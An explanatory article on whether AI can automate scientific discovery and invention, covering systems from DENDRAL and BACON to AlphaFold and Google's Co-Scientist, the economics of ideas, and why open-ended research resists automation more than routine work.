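# Whether AI can automate scientific discovery and invention, and how that differs from automating routine work

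## What it means to automate discovery and invention

Automating discovery and invention means using machines to find new knowledge and create new technology. Computer scientists have pursued it since the 1960s, when a group at Stanford University began a program that worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory data. Later programs rediscovered laws of physics, ran experiments on yeast and predicted the shapes of nearly all catalogued proteins. Since 2024, systems built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, have carried out whole computational research projects, from the first idea to the written paper. Economists also follow the subject, because living standards rise in the long run mostly through improvements in technology. A machine that produces new technology might therefore change an economy in ways that a machine for sewing shirts or filing invoices does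 not. Researchers disagree about how large that difference is and whether anyone can build such a machine.

A discovery is something true about the world, or about mathematics, that nobody knew before. An invention is a new product, process or method that works. Either can come without the other. People brewed beer for thousands of years before anyone found out that yeast is alive, and many theorems have no practical use. Research and development (R&D) covers the organised pursuit of both. National statistical offices measure it using the definition in the OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*. The definition covers basic research, which seeks knowledge with no use in view; applied research, which seeks knowledge for a practical aim; and experimental development, which turns knowledge into new or better products and processes. To count as R&D, work must be novel, creative, uncertain in its outcome,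 systematic, and transferable or reproducible.

In that definition, the OECD treats human input as inherent to creativity and requires every R&D project to include a researcher. Under a literal reading, a laboratory with no people in it would do no R&D, even if it produced many new drugs. This requirement is useful for designing surveys of staff and budgets, but it is not evidence about what machines can do.

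### The stages of research

Machines have taken over some stages of research more than others. One example is the search for a solid that conducts lithium ions. Battery makers want such a solid for the electrolyte, the layer that ions cross as a battery charges and discharges.

Someone first has to choose the question, such as deciding that better batteries deserve the effort and that the electrolyte is the part to work on. In *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed*, Kohli (2026) describes how his science team at the AI laboratory Google DeepMind chooses. The team looks for "root node" problems, whose solutions would allow progress on many others, and prefers those that scientists expect traditional methods to leave unsolved for another decade.

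The next step is to form a hypothesis, in this case that a particular arrangement of atoms will hold together and let lithium through. DeepMind's program GNoME produces many such hypotheses. It was trained on about 48,000 known stable materials and proposed 2.2 million new ones, of which it predicted that 380,000 would be stable. The candidates included more than 500 possible lithium-ion conductors, 25 times as many as earlier work had reported. Kohli equates the release of these candidates with eight hundred years of scientific progress, but this comparison counts only candidates, and he adds that people must still make and test the promising ones.

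Designing an experiment to make a material means choosing the starting powders, the furnace temperature and the measurement that would show whether the right material came out. In an automated laboratory, software chooses the experiments and robots run them, mixing and heating the powders and measuring the result. The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California made dozens of inorganic compounds this way.

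Then somebody has to judge the result, and the A-Lab shows why this should be a separate stage. After its robots had finished their work, other scientists questioned whether the lab had correctly identified the compounds it made. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) cites this dispute as a sign of how much a claimed success depends on trustworthy measurement.

Last, the material has to become something people use. A factory must make it by the tonne at an affordable price, and the battery must survive years of charging without catching fire. For a new drug, the equivalent is the clinical trial, which Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, describes as still costly and still taking years. Most of the sequence after the hypothesis is therefore validation, which means finding out by proof, experiment or trial whether an idea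 is right or works. The sequence also loops, so if a pellet cracks, the chemist goes back to the furnace settings or the choice of material.

### Tools and whole systems

A program that does one of these stages is a tool, even if it does that stage better than any person. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, reserves the term "AI Scientist" for a system that completes the full cycle of forming hypotheses from existing knowledge, testing them with experiments, and using the results to revise that knowledge. A break anywhere in the cycle, he writes, "returns the system to the status of a tool". King built Adam, the first robot to fit this definition, so he has an interest in how the term is defined. The distinction is still useful, because a person who must carry results from one stage to the next limits the speed of the whole process.

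Between the tool and the complete scientist King sets out six levels, numbered by how much people still do:

| Level | What the system does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Calculations and searches on request | Everything else |
| 1 | One bounded research task, such as analysing a dataset | Define the task and interpret the result |
| 2 | Several linked tasks | Select, approve and pass information along |
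| 3 | Chooses, runs and analyses experiments in a closed loop | Fix the question and the permitted actions |
| 4 | Sets its own smaller questions within a broad field | Set goals, resources and review points |
| 5 | Finds important problems and invents new concepts and methods | Take no part in the discovery process |

The levels measure independence and nothing else. A Level 3 system may find something important while a Level 5 system turns out trivia.

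They also leave open who decides that a result is right. *AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey with its own five-level scale, tracks that authority separately from who does the work, and finds that even systems that execute a whole pipeline mostly leave people to decide whether to accept the results. Ding and colleagues audited 24 research systems, most of them for computational work, and rated nine as closed loops. In seven of the nine, the loop amounted to mechanical re-running. For an eighth, the only evidence was its authors' word. Only one had outside validation inside the loop, and it predates language-model agents. The auditors agreed with one another less often about autonomy than about which files a team had released, so the exact split is uncertain, but claims that a system "closes the loop" should be checked.

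### From DENDRAL to language-model agents

DENDRAL, the Stanford program, grew out of the search for life on Mars. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg wanted to identify unfamiliar compounds from a mass spectrometer, an instrument that breaks molecules up and sorts the fragments by mass. In 1965 he and the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum set to work on the problem. Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues (1993), in *DENDRAL*, lay out the method in three steps:

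1. A planning program derives constraints from the spectrum.
2. A generator lists every molecular structure that satisfies them, each exactly once.
3. A testing program predicts the spectrum each candidate would give and rejects those that fit the measured one badly.

In one recorded session, a user entered ten facts and assumptions about a compound with 12 carbon atoms, 14 hydrogens and one oxygen, and the structure generator returned 47 possible structures. Chemists chose the compound, ran the spectrometer and selected the final structure. Encoding their knowledge took thousands of hours. Lindsay and colleagues concluded that helping people solve problems was a more realistic aim than doing their jobs for them.

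BACON, a family of programs developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the late 1970s and 1980s, derived laws from tables of measurements. Kepler's third law, which relates a planet's distance from the Sun (D) to the time it takes to orbit (P), illustrates the procedure. Suppose three planets have distances 1, 4 and 9 and periods 1, 8 and 27. D and P rise together, so the program tries their ratio, D/P, which is 1, 0.5 and 0.33. D/P falls as D rises, so the program multiplies them and gets D²/P, which is 1, 2 and 3. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so it multiplies those and gets D³/P², which is 1 for all three planets. The program stops because it has found a constant, and Kepler's law is that D³/P² is constant. Langley reports in *Rediscovering Physics with BACON.3* that the same few rules of thumb recovered the ideal gas law, Coulomb's law and Ohm's law.

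How much of this the program did by itself is debatable. Heeffer, in *Models of Scientific Discovery*, points out that BACON's creators admitted contriving the planetary figures above to fit the law. A later version worked with rougher figures for six real planets. For the law of refraction, which describes how light bends on entering water, the creators told one version to look at the sines of the angles, which gave it most of the answer. Heeffer also tried Ptolemy's second-century table of angles, which remained an authority for many centuries. Its figures fit a quadratic equation perfectly, so a version of BACON that could fit curves should have found a tidy but incorrect law. Bradshaw, Langley and Simon (1983), who worked on BACON, say in *Studying Scientific Discovery by Computer Simulation* that they mainly study how to get from data to laws, and that gathering data and inventing instruments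 are other parts of discovery. Heeffer's examples show how much of discovery depends on those other parts.

Adam, a robotic system that King's group at Aberystwyth University in Wales presented in 2009, could gather its own data. It studied "orphan" enzymes, which biologists believed yeast must have although nobody knew which genes made them. Adam's software used a logical model of yeast metabolism, covering about 1,200 genes, to propose a gene for an orphan enzyme. It then predicted how yeast lacking that gene would grow on particular nutrients and designed an experiment to test the prediction. Adam grew the yeast using robot arms and incubators, and the software compared the growth curves. The system could start more than a thousand such experiments a day.

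Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes, and its experiments supported 12 that had no earlier evidence. Six others already had strong support in the literature, but Adam's database was incomplete and wrongly listed the enzymes as orphans. The team then checked three of the genes by hand, with direct chemical tests, and confirmed them. King's group called the new knowledge modest but not trivial, which seems fair. People had chosen the problem and set tight limits on it. According to the University of Cambridge, two of its biologists helped to build the metabolic model and designed the basic format of the experiments. Within those limits, Adam formed hypotheses, designed and ran tests, and judged the results without human help.

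AlphaFold did much less of the process but mattered far more. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and finding one shape in the laboratory could take years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. In a 2020 contest, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted shapes from amino-acid sequences with a typical error of 1.5 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre), against 3.5 for the next best method. DeepMind has since published predictions for more than 200 million proteins, and Kohli says over three million scientists have used them. He credits the fit between the method and the problem, which had an enormous space of possible shapes, a clear measure of success, and plenty of known structures to learn from. Those structures came from decades of experiments that cost about $20 billion, according to Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?*. People had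 also posed the question some fifty years earlier. Within the six stages, AlphaFold supplies a hypothesis about a protein's shape, often one good enough that researchers can skip the experiment. It does not predict what the protein does, so researchers still have to plan the work to find out.

The language-model agents that followed are broader and less dependable. The AI Scientist, released by the company Sakana AI in 2024, generates ideas in machine-learning research, writes and runs the code, analyses the output, drafts a paper and produces a simulated peer review. In 2025 a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference accepted a paper written by the system's second version. Its experiments all run in software, and King judges the findings of such pipelines largely incremental. Google's AI co-scientist, announced in 2025, covers fewer stages but aims at biology. Several agents propose,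 debate and rank hypotheses, and people do the laboratory work. Two microbiologists at Imperial College London gave it a question whose answer they had found but not yet published, and it returned their answer among a number of poor ideas. One of them, José Penadés, told Quanta Magazine that asking the question was "the most valuable thing", and that he did not know whether a machine could ask a very good one.

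By late 2026, AI plays a part in nearly every stage of research, but in most projects it is still a tool that researchers use to read the literature, write code, predict structures, propose molecules and choose experiments. In mathematics, where a computer can check a proof, AI has settled problems that had been open for decades. Automated laboratories run closed loops of experiments in chemistry, materials science and protein engineering. Stanford HAI counted about 80,150 AI-related publications in the natural sciences in 2025, a quarter more than the year before and almost 7% of those fields' output. It also reports that in many fields AI can propose more than scientists have the resources to test. In August 2026, King found no system with the breadth and open-ended independence of a first-rate human scientist, and few that chose their own problems or invented new experimental techniques.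 In their December 2026 review, *Autonomous scientific discovery*, Guo, Di and colleagues expect people to stay central to framing problems and answering for results.

It is unclear whether machines can take over every stage of discovery and invention, from choosing a question to the slow work of proving that the result works in use, and what happens if they take over only some. For example, if a ten-year battery project spends one year looking for a candidate material, an instant search would shorten it to nine years. The project could be shorter still if the search also found materials that fail less often.

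## How inventive work differs from routine work

Economists who study automation usually break jobs into tasks and ask which ones a machine can do. *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003) offers a widely used distinction between routine and non-routine tasks. A task is routine if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules, as in monitoring the temperature of a steel finishing line. It is non-routine if nobody understands it well enough to write down the rules. The paper's examples are driving through city traffic and reading the handwriting on a cheque, which most adults can do but can't explain. In American data for 1960 to 1998, industries that adopted computers used less routine labour and more problem-solving and communication. Creative work was clearly among the tasks left to people, because computers seemed to need explicit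 instructions.

Machine learning removed that limit. Software now reads handwriting and drives taxis, although nobody could write out full rules for either. To build a handwriting reader, engineers collect thousands of images along with the correct readings, and an algorithm adjusts the program until its answers match. Where nobody can supply the right answers, engineers can use reinforcement learning, in which a program makes many attempts, gets a score for each, and shifts towards whatever scored well. Automating a task no longer requires written rules, but it still requires examples or a way to score attempts. O'Reilly's *Software 2.0 Means Verifiable AI* quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who says that older software easily automates what people can specify, while the newer kind easily automates what they can verify.

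Work is best described as routine if people know its steps and its standard of success in advance and do it many times. Running a payroll is routine because contracts and tax law determine the right answer, and every past month supplies examples. Inventive work differs in several ways. Some make it harder to automate, and others change its value once a machine does it.

### Goals, feedback and examples

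A payroll clerk already knows what a correct payslip is, but inventors and scientists often have to work out what they are looking for. Battleday and Gershman (2024), in *Artificial intelligence for science*, call this the "hard problem" of research. The "easy problem" is to optimise something that scientists have already specified. Protein folding was easy in this sense, even though AlphaFold took a lot of engineering.

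One of their examples of the hard problem is the discovery of oxygen. Eighteenth-century chemists knew that lead gains weight when it is slowly heated. This was hard to explain under the theory of the time, which held that heated metals give off a substance called phlogiston. A program called STAHLp can "discover" oxygen from two beliefs about mercury by finding that they lead to a contradiction and repairing it. But its creators had picked those two beliefs out of a mass of conflicting reports, and one of the beliefs already listed a gas as an ingredient. Most chemists in continental Europe at the time would not have accepted that air could combine chemically with other substances. Antoine Lavoisier had to treat air as a chemical ingredient, and account for its weight, before there was an equation to balance.

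Battleday and Gershman think a graduate student looking for a thesis topic faces a modest version of the same problem. But many inventions start from a goal someone else has set. A battery company looking for a better electrolyte knows roughly what it wants and leaves open only the trade-offs, such as how much battery life to give up for a lower price.

Feedback is also slower and rarer in inventive work. An employee whose pay is short will complain within the month. The essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* lists five properties that make a task easy to train an AI system on:

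- People agree on what a good answer is.
- Checking an answer takes seconds.
- Many checks can run at once.
- The check tracks real quality closely.
- The scores rank answers from better to worse.

Much research lacks quick, reliable feedback. For example, a diet of nothing but bison and broccoli takes a moment to propose and years to test. A chemist who has to charge and discharge battery cells for years gets few results in a career, and a bad result may reflect a badly made cell rather than a bad idea. People still invent things under these conditions, but slow feedback is a bigger handicap for current machine-learning methods, which need far more practice than a person does.

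Past examples are also less useful for inventive work than for routine work. Next month's payroll will look much like last month's, but an inventor is looking for something that isn't in the records. Chemists before Lavoisier weighed solids and liquids but did not routinely measure the surrounding air, so a program trained on their notebooks would have lacked the most important measurements. The problem is less severe when a new case resembles past ones. AlphaFold can predict the shape of an unfamiliar protein because that protein folds according to the same physics as familiar ones.

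A program that can test its own attempts also depends less on old examples. Software that reads handwritten cheques has to work on millions it has never seen, whereas an inventor may need to solve only one problem, so a program can practise on that problem until it succeeds. Google's AlphaEvolve does this by proposing solutions, scoring them and building on the best. It has been used, for example, to look for the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven hexagons of a given size. This approach gets around the shortage of examples, but only where solutions can be scored quickly.

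### What an invention is worth

Once someone finds an idea, everyone can use it at the same time. Economists call such a good non-rival, meaning that one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else. For example, every farm can use the same method for growing more wheat, whereas a sack of wheat that feeds one household can't also feed another. Patents and secrecy can still keep people from using an idea.

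The value of an idea grows with the number of people who can use it, while the cost of finding it stays the same. Suppose a new hull coating cuts a ship's fuel use by 1%. A company that spends $1 million a year on fuel saves $10,000. If shipowners who together spend $100 billion a year on fuel adopt the coating, they save $1 billion, and nobody has to invent it again. A month's payroll run, by contrast, serves one employer for one month. Payroll software is itself an invention that any number of firms can copy, but each firm still has to run it on its own data. Economists' growth equations treat research separately from ordinary production mainly because ideas can be reused in this way.

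It also means that a second copy of an invention usually adds little. The thousandth correct payslip is as useful to its recipient as the first was to someone else. But biology gained little from the six of Adam's hypotheses that the literature already supported, although Adam had done the same work on them as on its new findings. However, repeating a result helps to confirm it, and a second route to the same product may be cheaper or avoid a patent.

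Duplicated work matters more for machines than for people because machines are easy to copy. A thousand copies of a payroll program can do a thousand times the work, but if the same question is given to a thousand copies of one language model, they may all produce much the same idea. The survey *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites evidence that research agents explore a narrower range of questions than people do.

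Most of the value of inventive work comes from a few extreme successes. A drug company may abandon dozens of candidates and support itself for a decade with sales of the one that works. Routine work such as payroll has no equivalent, because one correct payslip can't make up for a hundred wrong ones.

### The average and the best

Employers judge a payroll system by its error rate. If it gets 1% of 10,000 payslips wrong, 100 people receive the wrong pay, and the employer will probably look for another system. The value of a search for inventions, however, depends on its best result. Even if 99% of 10,000 proposals are useless, the other 100 may include something valuable.

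To see how much repeated tries can add, suppose the quality of a try follows a normal distribution, the bell curve that describes people's heights. About 99.38% of single tries fall below a level 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. The chance that 100 independent tries all fall below it is 0.9938^100, or about 54%, so the chance that at least one beats it is about 46%. The middle column of the table gives the average quality of the best try. The last column gives the quality of the try picked by an imperfect judge whose scores have a correlation of 0.5 with true quality.

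| Number of tries | Best try (standard deviations above the mean) | Try picked by the imperfect judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 1.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 2.4 |

Suppose a skilled team's average try is two standard deviations better than that of a cheap, unreliable machine, and both vary by the same amount. An average try by the machine is then worse than about 98% of the team's. If the team makes ten tries, its best will be about 3.5 standard deviations above the machine's average. The machine's best try falls short of that with 1,000 tries but exceeds it with 10,000. Cheap, unreliable attempts can therefore be worthwhile in invention, although they would be disastrous in payroll.

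More variety among the machine's tries also helps. If their spread were 50% wider, the best of 10,000 would rise from 3.9 standard deviations above the original average to 5.8, a far larger gain than from raising the average by half of the original standard deviation. But if most of the 10,000 tries are near-copies of one another, they are equivalent to far fewer independent tries.

The bell curve probably understates the gain from more tries, because inventions differ in value much more than people differ in height. Suppose one invention in 100 is worth at least ten units, one in 10,000 is worth at least a hundred, and the pattern continues. Going from 100 tries to 10,000 then makes the best one about ten times as valuable. Nobody knows in advance how extreme the successes in a given field will be, so it is hard to say how many tries are worth making.

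Extra tries help only if the best one can be recognised. With the imperfect judge, a million tries yield slightly less than 100 tries with a perfect judge, and the machine's 10,000 tries yield 1.9, which is worse than an average try by the skilled team. If the scores are unrelated to quality, extra tries add nothing. Rare measurement errors can be even worse. If an instrument gives a far too high reading once in every thousand tests, 10,000 tests will produce about ten such readings, which may outrank every real success.

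Even human experts judge research imperfectly. In 2014 and 2021, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS sent the same papers to two separate committees. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that a rerun would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Ideas are harder to judge before anyone has tried them. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* reports that reviewers rated a language model's research ideas as more novel than those of human researchers, but less feasible. After experts carried out the ideas, the novelty advantage disappeared, and reviewers rated the finished projects based on human ideas higher.

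A reliable test solves the problem of recognizing good ideas, but testing an idea may cost more than producing it. If a model produces ideas at ten cents each and a laboratory test costs $1,000, then 10,000 ideas cost $1,000 to produce and $10 million to test. Producing the ideas for free would save only as much as skipping one test, so better guesses about which ideas to test would reduce the total far more.

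### Routine research and improvised routine

Research includes routine work as well as inventive work. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, treats research as a set of tasks and lists what an economist might do in a project that uses US government records. The economist thinks of a question and a way to answer it, gets approval from the Census Bureau, learns how the databases are organised, writes code, checks whether the results hold up, and completes a disclosure process before releasing them. Several of these steps are more like processing payroll than making a scientific discovery. Cleaning data is also routine, as is repeating an assay (a standard laboratory test) on the five-hundredth sample, where a laboratory wants consistency and gains nothing from an occasional brilliant result.

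Research managers can also make a task more routine. Autor and colleagues cite the economist Herbert Simon's observation that controlling the environment can substitute for flexibility. A robot can fit a windscreen without much skill at seeing or reaching if the assembly line always puts the car in the same place. Automated laboratories similarly keep standard containers in fixed positions, so a robot can do experiments that it could not do on a cluttered bench.

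Many jobs that sound routine need improvisation. A payroll clerk may have to deal with an employee who moved abroad halfway through the month, or with two records that contradict each other. Autor and colleagues list responding to discrepancies as one of the problem-solving tasks that become more valuable as computers take over the repetitive ones. They also warn against assuming that a machine has to do everything a worker did. Cash machines took over much of a bank teller's work even though they couldn't verify a signature or make polite conversation.

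Sorting tasks is therefore more useful than sorting occupations, and how hard a task is to automate should be considered separately from how its results create value. Proving an open conjecture in mathematics creates value in the same way as invention, since one proof makes up for any number of failed attempts and a second copy adds little. Yet a computer can check a formal proof at least as reliably as it can check a payslip. Inexpensive, unreliable attempts should work best on problems like this, and AI has made some of its clearest discoveries in mathematics.

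### Whether the gap is widening

If current methods learn best on tasks whose answers are easy to check, AI may keep getting better at those tasks while lagging at the rest of research. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue that this is already happening, and they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones.

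Their main evidence is the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, which all three helped to run. The team took the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers and gave each to an AI agent, with six days, $3,000 for model use, and additional computing power for experiments. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the original papers' authors graded the agents' papers and rejected both, scoring them two and one out of six.

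The agents failed mostly through poor judgement. They proposed directions close to those of the original authors, then dropped them after tests on small or artificial datasets. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the model budget unspent. When automated reviewers criticised the research design, the agents added caveats and carried on. A second model, tried on one of the questions, failed in nearly all the same ways.

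This is good evidence of a gap, though it comes from only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI system had written them. It cannot show that the gap is growing, because it comes from a single point in time. Tests by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, have the same limitation. On METR's original tasks, most of which had clear answers, the length of task that the best models could complete had doubled every four months. In November 2026 METR added tasks that need more judgement, including one in which models designed new evaluations for its staff to score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff considered none of the designs useful.

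In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares the task length that benchmarks suggest models can manage with what OpenAI and Google recorded on real work inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Between June and October, OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly than the extrapolations predicted. But real work differs from benchmarks in many ways besides being harder to check, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of verifiability.

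Todd (2026), in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, objects that people confuse AI being worse at something with AI not improving at it. Todd thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are hard to check, and that the usual training methods still work on them but take longer. In one of Todd's examples, experts and models both scored more than a thousand arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety. The models' scores have moved steadily closer to the experts' for three years, and on that trend the models would match human experts in the first half of 2028. On a benchmark of realistic legal work, the best models went from completing no tasks in March 2026 to completing about 16% in November. Todd accepts that research taste and conceptual reasoning may be improving more slowly than average.

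Both sides could be right, since AI could be improving quickly at open-ended work and even faster at work that is easy to check. Todd's examples show rapid progress beyond mathematics and code, but each is a task that somebody has already defined and found a way to grade. They leave out the part of research that Battleday and Gershman call hard. A better test would give successive generations of models the same kind of open-ended project, as Kapoor and colleagues plan to do.

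## Choosing questions and forming hypotheses

A research project starts with choosing a question and guessing at an answer. Economists usually describe the guess as a new combination of old ideas. Thomas Edison, for example, arrived at household electric lighting by combining the light bulb with the gas companies' distribution system. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) takes this example from the economist Martin Weitzman, who built a model of growth on the same principle in 1998. In his model, researchers combine existing ideas as a gardener cross-pollinates plants, and each useful result can be used in later combinations.

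### Combinations and the burden of knowledge

A small stock of ideas allows many combinations. A hundred ideas make 4,950 pairs. If one pair in a hundred yields a useful new idea, the stock grows to about 150 ideas, which make 11,175 pairs. If any number of ideas can be combined, 20 ideas give more than a million combinations, and 300 give more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Weitzman concluded that people would not run out of combinations to try, and that economic growth would depend on how many they had the resources to develop.

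Researchers therefore need some sense of which ingredients belong together. *AI in Research & Development*, a talk by Jones (2026) at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, gives the example of a rocket engineer, who doesn't start with the spice rack. That sense comes from expertise, which has become narrower because of what Jones calls the "burden of knowledge". The stock of ideas keeps growing while one person's capacity to learn does not, so each expert masters a smaller share. Jones cites a study which found that papers and patents tended to have less impact the further they moved from their authors' earlier work, and that this penalty was steeper in the 2010s than in the 1970s.

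A language model is trained on text about biochemistry, rockets and economics, so it has far more ideas to combine than any specialist does. It can also try a combination for very little money. But its training text includes only what people wrote down and made available. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) points out that models lack tacit knowledge, such as the knack of getting a cell line to grow. The training text also contains few negative results, because scientists seldom publish experiments that failed. A combination that looks untried may already have been abandoned by several laboratories that never published their results.

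The evidence on whether AI widens research is mixed. Bazzichi and colleagues cite an analysis of natural-science papers from 1980 to 2025 that found AI adoption went along with a 4.63% narrowing in the range of topics. A likely reason is that AI works best where data are plentiful, which draws researchers to the same well-studied areas. Most of that period came before chatbots, so the figure mainly reflects specialised tools, not systems trained on a wide range of text. AlphaFold widened research in at least one respect. After its release, basic research on proteins with previously unknown structures increased relative to research on those with known structures.

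Firms may also have reasons to ignore distant ideas that AI puts within reach. In a model by Bazzichi and colleagues, an unusual combination of ideas is harder to get working but earns more if it succeeds, because the inventor has a monopoly until somebody improves on it. AI makes unusual combinations easier, but it also helps rivals, so the monopoly ends sooner. Under some conditions, firms first use AI to attempt more radical inventions, then return to incremental ones as they automate more of their research. In models by the economist Joshua Gans, the order is reversed and only highly capable AI favours novelty, so theory alone doesn't settle whether AI will lead firms to attempt more radical inventions.

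### Four stages multiplied together

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, separate the choice of a question from the search for an idea, and both from the work that follows. Suppose a team wants a drug that binds to a malfunctioning protein. The question may arise when the team notices that no known small molecule does so. The idea identifies a family of molecules that might contain one, along with the criteria for success. The design is a particular molecule, and the test measures whether it binds. Agrawal and colleagues multiply the team's productivity at the four stages:

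Research productivity = question × idea × design × test

The question term is the chance that the team thinks of a question in a given period. The idea term reflects how well the team searches existing knowledge for an answer. The design term is the chance that any one test succeeds. The test term is the number of tests a scientist can run. The invented figures below show how one weak stage can cancel a large gain elsewhere.

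| Situation | Chance of a good question | Chance of a workable idea | Chance that a test succeeds | Tests per year | Successes per year from 100 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.001 | 50 | 1 |
| AI improves designs tenfold | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.01 | 50 | 10 |
| Same, but good questions are ten times rarer | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.01 | 50 | 1 |

Multiplication is a fairly generous assumption, because it also lets a strong design stage make up for a shortage of good questions, at least until nearly every test succeeds. Strong design can't make up for having no good questions at all, since even a thousand perfect molecules for the wrong protein would treat nobody.

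In the model, nearly all the difficulty of the idea stage lies in judging which combinations of ideas to examine. The number of possible combinations doubles with each new idea, but Agrawal and colleagues assume that the number a team can search rises only in proportion to the number of ideas, at about 0.69 combinations per idea. A team with 1,000 ideas would look at 693 combinations out of a total with 302 digits. Agrawal and colleagues describe this assumption as strong. It keeps the model consistent with a standard growth equation and isn't a measurement of how scientists search.

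Agrawal and colleagues expect people to keep an advantage in this kind of judgement for perhaps ten years, especially where data are sparse. Their main example is abduction, which means guessing an explanation for a surprising fact. They treat the ARC puzzles as a pure case of it, because the solver has to infer, from two or three examples, a rule for transforming a grid. In early 2024 leading models solved no more than about 9% of the puzzles, and by the end of the year one system had reached 87.5%. On a harder version, scores fell to low single digits, but by January 2026 the best was 54.2%, against 60% for an individual person. Agrawal and colleagues still expect a gap to persist across the wider range of things people judge. They may be right, but the puzzles are weak support for that view. A stronger reason is that a scientist with an odd result often doesn't know whether there is anything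 to explain, whereas each puzzle has a correct answer that someone chose beforehand.

### How Co-Scientist forms a hypothesis

Google's AI co-scientist, now simply Co-Scientist, is a good system to examine because its developers have described its workings in detail and laboratories have tested its proposals. A scientist types in a goal, along with constraints such as which experimental techniques are available. A supervisor program then divides the work among several agents, all running on Google's Gemini model with different instructions. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, set out a cycle with four main steps:

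1. A generation agent searches the literature and drafts hypotheses. It may stage a debate among imaginary experts, or look for a chain of assumptions that would amount to a discovery if each one held.
2. A reflection agent criticises the drafts. A quick review discards the obvious failures, and a fuller one looks for earlier work. A deeper check splits a hypothesis into its assumptions and examines each separately, since an error may be fatal or merely need fixing.
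3. A ranking agent runs a tournament using Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. Each hypothesis starts at 1,200 points and gains or loses them in head-to-head comparisons. The leaders get a debate lasting several turns, and the rest get a shorter comparison.
4. An evolution agent revises the leaders by filling gaps, simplifying them or combining their best parts. The new versions then enter the tournament.

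Another agent groups similar hypotheses, which helps with near-copies. A different agent looks for recurring criticisms and adds them to every agent's instructions for the next round. The underlying model doesn't change, so anything the system learns during a run is in its notes and instructions.

Across 203 research goals, the hypotheses Co-Scientist produced later in a run had higher ratings than earlier ones. But the system's own agents assign those ratings and could be wrong, so the rise doesn't establish that the hypotheses improved. Gottweis and colleagues also asked biomedical experts to rank the output of Co-Scientist and three ordinary language models on 11 goals, from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, but random ranking would have given 2.5, so the experts' preference was slight. They rated its hypotheses 3.64 out of 5 for novelty and 3.09 for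 impact.

### What the laboratories found

Experiments are a better test. In one set, the researchers used Co-Scientist to look for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. Oncologists reviewed 30 of its top candidates and chose five, three of which inhibited leukaemia cells in a dish. Those three already had some evidence in their favour. One, binimetinib, had shown limited benefit on its own in a trial with heavily treated patients, and Co-Scientist suggested using it earlier in the disease.

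The researchers then asked for candidates with no previous laboratory evidence that they worked against this leukaemia. Experts picked three to test, and one, KIRA6, looked promising. It reached half its maximum effect at 10 nanomolar in one line of leukaemia cells, compared with 180 in a line of non-leukaemic cells, so there might be a dose that kills the cancer and spares healthy tissue. But two other leukaemia lines needed 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, so the drug would affect the non-leukaemic cells first. KIRA6 is therefore a lead for some forms of the disease at best, and Gottweis and colleagues stress that drugs that work in cell cultures may not work in patients.

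In a study of liver fibrosis, the scarring that leads to cirrhosis, Gary Peltz of Stanford University chose two existing drugs after reviewing the literature, and Co-Scientist chose three. According to Google DeepMind, neither of Peltz's choices helped in tests on human liver cells, while two of Co-Scientist's blocked fibrosis and promoted regeneration. One of these two, vorinostat, is an approved cancer drug. Five drugs are too few to establish whether Co-Scientist or Peltz is better at choosing, but the results do show that Co-Scientist made a useful connection between diseases that an experienced specialist had missed.

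The best-known test is still the one at Imperial College London, where Penadés and his colleague Tiago Costa study small pieces of DNA that spread between bacteria and can carry antibiotic resistance. These elements hijack viruses that infect bacteria. They carry the genes for a virus's head but none for its tail, and a virus needs a tail to enter a cell. The Cognitive Revolution's *What did Google's AI Co-Scientist "Discover"?*, an interview with the two scientists, describes the puzzle of how elements without tails could spread so widely. A given tail fits only certain bacteria, yet the same elements turn up in different species. After years of work, the laboratory found that the elements pick up tails from many different viruses.

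The team gave Co-Scientist this solved puzzle because a new hypothesis might take years to check, according to Imperial College London's *Google's AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers*. Two days later, the system returned five explanations, with the correct one ranked first. Penadés emailed Google to ask whether it had accessed his computer, which it had not.

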